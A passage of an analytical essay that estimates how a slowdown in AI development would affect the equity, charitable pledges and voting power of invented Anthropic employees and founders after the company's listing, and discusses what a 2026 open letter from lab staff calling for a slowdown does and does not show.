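The loss still matters, because daily swings partly cancel out over the years, whereas a permanent cap would lower the value of the shares for good. If the early hire's shares would be worth $200 million in 2030 without a cap and $120 million with one, the cap costs her $80 million, however much the price moves in between. But the swings do show that lab staff are used to enormous changes in their paper wealth. A person who can put up with a $59 million swing may be less frightened of a $9 million loss than you'd expect from the sum alone.

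Employees who sell shares lose less if the price later falls. If the early hire sold 10% of her shares on the first day, a 37% fall before the annual results would cost her $33 million at the offer price. If she also sold the 35% allowed after the results, the same fall after that sale would cost her about $20 million. By spring 2027, staff who sell as much as they can will therefore stand to lose much less from a slowdown than they did at the listing, even if Anthropic's value doesn't change.

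### Why recent hires may feel a loss most

The early hire loses fifty times as many dollars as the 2026 hire from the same percentage fall, but still has $60 million after the worst event in the table, which is more than most people could spend. Even at $49.80 a share, options from 2023 with an exercise price of 52 cents would be worth more than ninety times what they cost to exercise.

A smaller fall would erase the 2026 hire's gains. Investors were paying $58.90 a share when he joined, which made the RSUs the lab promised him worth about $1.42 million. A 29% fall from the offer price would wipe out everything he has gained since, and a 37% fall would leave his award worth 11% less than the lab promised. If the company valued a new employee's RSUs at the 3 December closing price of $121.04, any fall from that price would leave them worth less than promised.

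He also can't sell RSUs that haven't vested, so neither the January window nor a trading plan protects him from a fall in their value. He must stay for most of four years to collect the full $1.26 million, and he will owe a large part of it in tax. He may have chosen the lab over an employer that offered more cash, or taken on a mortgage that he can afford only if the RSUs keep their value.

Future salary complicates the comparison because it makes up much of a recent hire's lifetime resources. Suppose the 2026 hire has $200,000 of savings and expects after-tax salary worth $2 million over the rest of his career. A 37% fall in the share price then reduces his total resources by 18%, compared with 35% for the early hire, who has only $5 million outside the company. By the −1/W measure, the fall would still hurt the 2026 hire about ten times as much as the early hire, because he starts with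 so much less. If the lab also cut jobs, he would lose part of his future salary.

New grants could make up for some of his loss. Companies often set grants in dollars, so employees get more shares when the price is lower. A $500,000 grant is about 6,000 RSUs at $83 a share and about 9,600 after a 37% fall. If the price later recovers to $83, the extra 3,500 or so would be worth $294,000, or 40% of what he lost on his original award.

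Anthropic could afford to replace its employees' losses with new shares. In a 37% fall, all the RSUs its staff held in September would lose about $32 billion. Anthropic could make that up by issuing roughly 605 million new shares, and other shareholders would give up about 3% of the company. It would have a strong reason to consider this if rivals were trying to hire its staff. But Marcelo Ballve of the research firm Sacra said in The Business Times that Anthropic will probably reserve up-front equity for recruiting top talent now that it is listed, so assistants and other support staff could miss out.

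Recent hires can also leave. If Anthropic paused alone for a year, its rivals would be gaining customers and might offer the 2026 hire new equity to replace what he gave up. He would then avoid much of the loss from a solo pause, which is the largest a slowdown could cause. The early hire can change jobs too, but her vested shares would still be in Anthropic. An industry-wide pause would cause a smaller fall, but it would be harder to escape by changing jobs, because every lab's shares would lose value and none would be hiring quickly. A recent hire with good prospects elsewhere might therefore fear a year-long industry-wide pause almost as much as one at his own lab alone.

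### Shares promised to charity

Holders of much of Anthropic's equity have promised to give it away, so it won't become part of anyone's personal fortune. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one they donate. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each one they donate.

The next table supposes that each of the three invented employees pledges as much as the rules allow.

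| | Equity kept | Charities receive, with match | Employee's loss in a 37% fall | Charities' loss in a 37% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early hire | $50 million | $200 million | $18.5 million | $74 million |
| 2024 hire | $8.5 million | $3 million | $3.1 million | $1.1 million |
| 2026 hire | $1.95 million | $100,000 | $720,000 | $37,000 |

If the early hire pledges nothing, a 37% fall costs her $37 million. Pledging halves her own loss to $18.5 million, but her chosen charities then lose $74 million. If she cares about those gifts as much as about her own money, the fall costs her the equivalent of $92.5 million. The match therefore makes some generous employees more dependent on the share price. The 2024 hire, who joined a few weeks after the cut-off, has far less reason to think this way.

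TechCrunch estimates, relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, that staff have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that Anthropic's match could add $53 billion. These figures use a share price of about $95. At the offer price, the staff's pledges are worth about $20 billion, or roughly 9% of the $227 billion their options and RSUs are worth. Even if every pledge came out of that total, staff would keep more than $200 billion. The match is 2.3 times the pledges, so if most people pledged on the standard terms, about two-thirds of the pledged shares must belong to early staff with the three-to-one match.

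TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. If a year's delay for every lab cut the value of the pledges and the match by 9%, the charities would lose about $7 billion. A donor who wants to make AI safer would have to decide whether an extra year of preparation is worth more than what $7 billion could buy. Many would probably say yes, particularly as some of the money is for other causes. Still, an employee who wants no more money for herself could sincerely oppose a slowdown because she thinks the lab's success funds safety work.

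The founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That leaves each of them about $4 billion. A 37% fall in the company's value would cost each founder about $1.5 billion and the charities about $41 billion in total.

Anthropic's founders could soon make their personal fortunes safer under their lock-up agreement. Financial Express reported that they may transfer up to 29% of their covered shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or from mid-May at the latest. That is more than the 20% they intend to keep rather than donate. If they sold that 20% as soon as they could, their own money would no longer depend on Anthropic's share price, though their donations still would. The founders have announced no such plan, and selling that much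 would alarm other investors.

UA.News noted that the amount employees donate will depend on whether they keep their pledges and on the share price when they do. KSL reported that many can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and cited the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes. Until an employee donates her shares, her pledge reduces her financial interest in the company only to the extent that she intends to keep it.

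According to thezvi, staff also receive special Class E shares, which carry votes but no right to profits, almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge to charity. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to choose most of Anthropic's directors. The employees with the most votes on these special matters are therefore likely to be early staff who have pledged a large part of their wealth, which weakens the link between personal fortunes and control of the company.

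### The employees who asked for a slowdown

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, asked the US government to lead a slowdown. More than 1,100 lab employees signed it, including some of Anthropic's early staff, which would be surprising if equity made lab employees defend racing.

Sceptics can reply that the letter asked for the kind of slowdown that costs shareholders least. In the worked example, a year's delay costs the early hire $9 million if every lab stops and $37 million if only hers does. The sceptics are right about that difference, but $9 million is still a lot to give up voluntarily. If the slowdown applied only to American labs, and Chinese rivals took 10% of her lab's future business, she would lose $16 million.

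Signing the letter costs an employee much less than the policy it supports would. If all the signatures together raised the chance of a year's industry-wide delay by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $90,000 for the early hire, $9,000 for the 2024 hire and $1,800 for the 2026 hire. One person's signature would account for only a tiny part of that cost, so even someone who cared a great deal about money could comfortably sign if she also cared a little about safety. The letter therefore doesn't show how staff would behave if their own lab proposed a long pause and their choice could decide whether it happened.

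An employee who expects her own lab to slow down anyway can even have a financial motive to support an industry-wide slowdown. That motive was weaker in July than it became later, because Amodei hadn't yet published his essays and Anthropic hadn't yet announced its training delay.

People worried only about safety would also ask for coordination, so we can't tell from the request which motive mattered. A better test is whether any staff support measures that would cost them far more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Such a ban would block the automated research at the centre of Anthropic's business plan. But Coxon had already resigned, and one person's views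 are weak evidence of what 5,300 staff would support.

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret. Even if all 1,100 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about a fifth of its staff, and the true fraction must be lower if employees of other labs signed too. Those who didn't sign may have opposed a slowdown, disliked the wording, feared for their careers or avoided open letters altogether. The letter does rule out the crudest version of the claim, that large holdings make lab employees as a group unwilling to support any slowdown. Anthropic's signatories were still exposed to a fall in the company's value, because its shares were still private in July and the only recent chance to sell had been the April tender offer.
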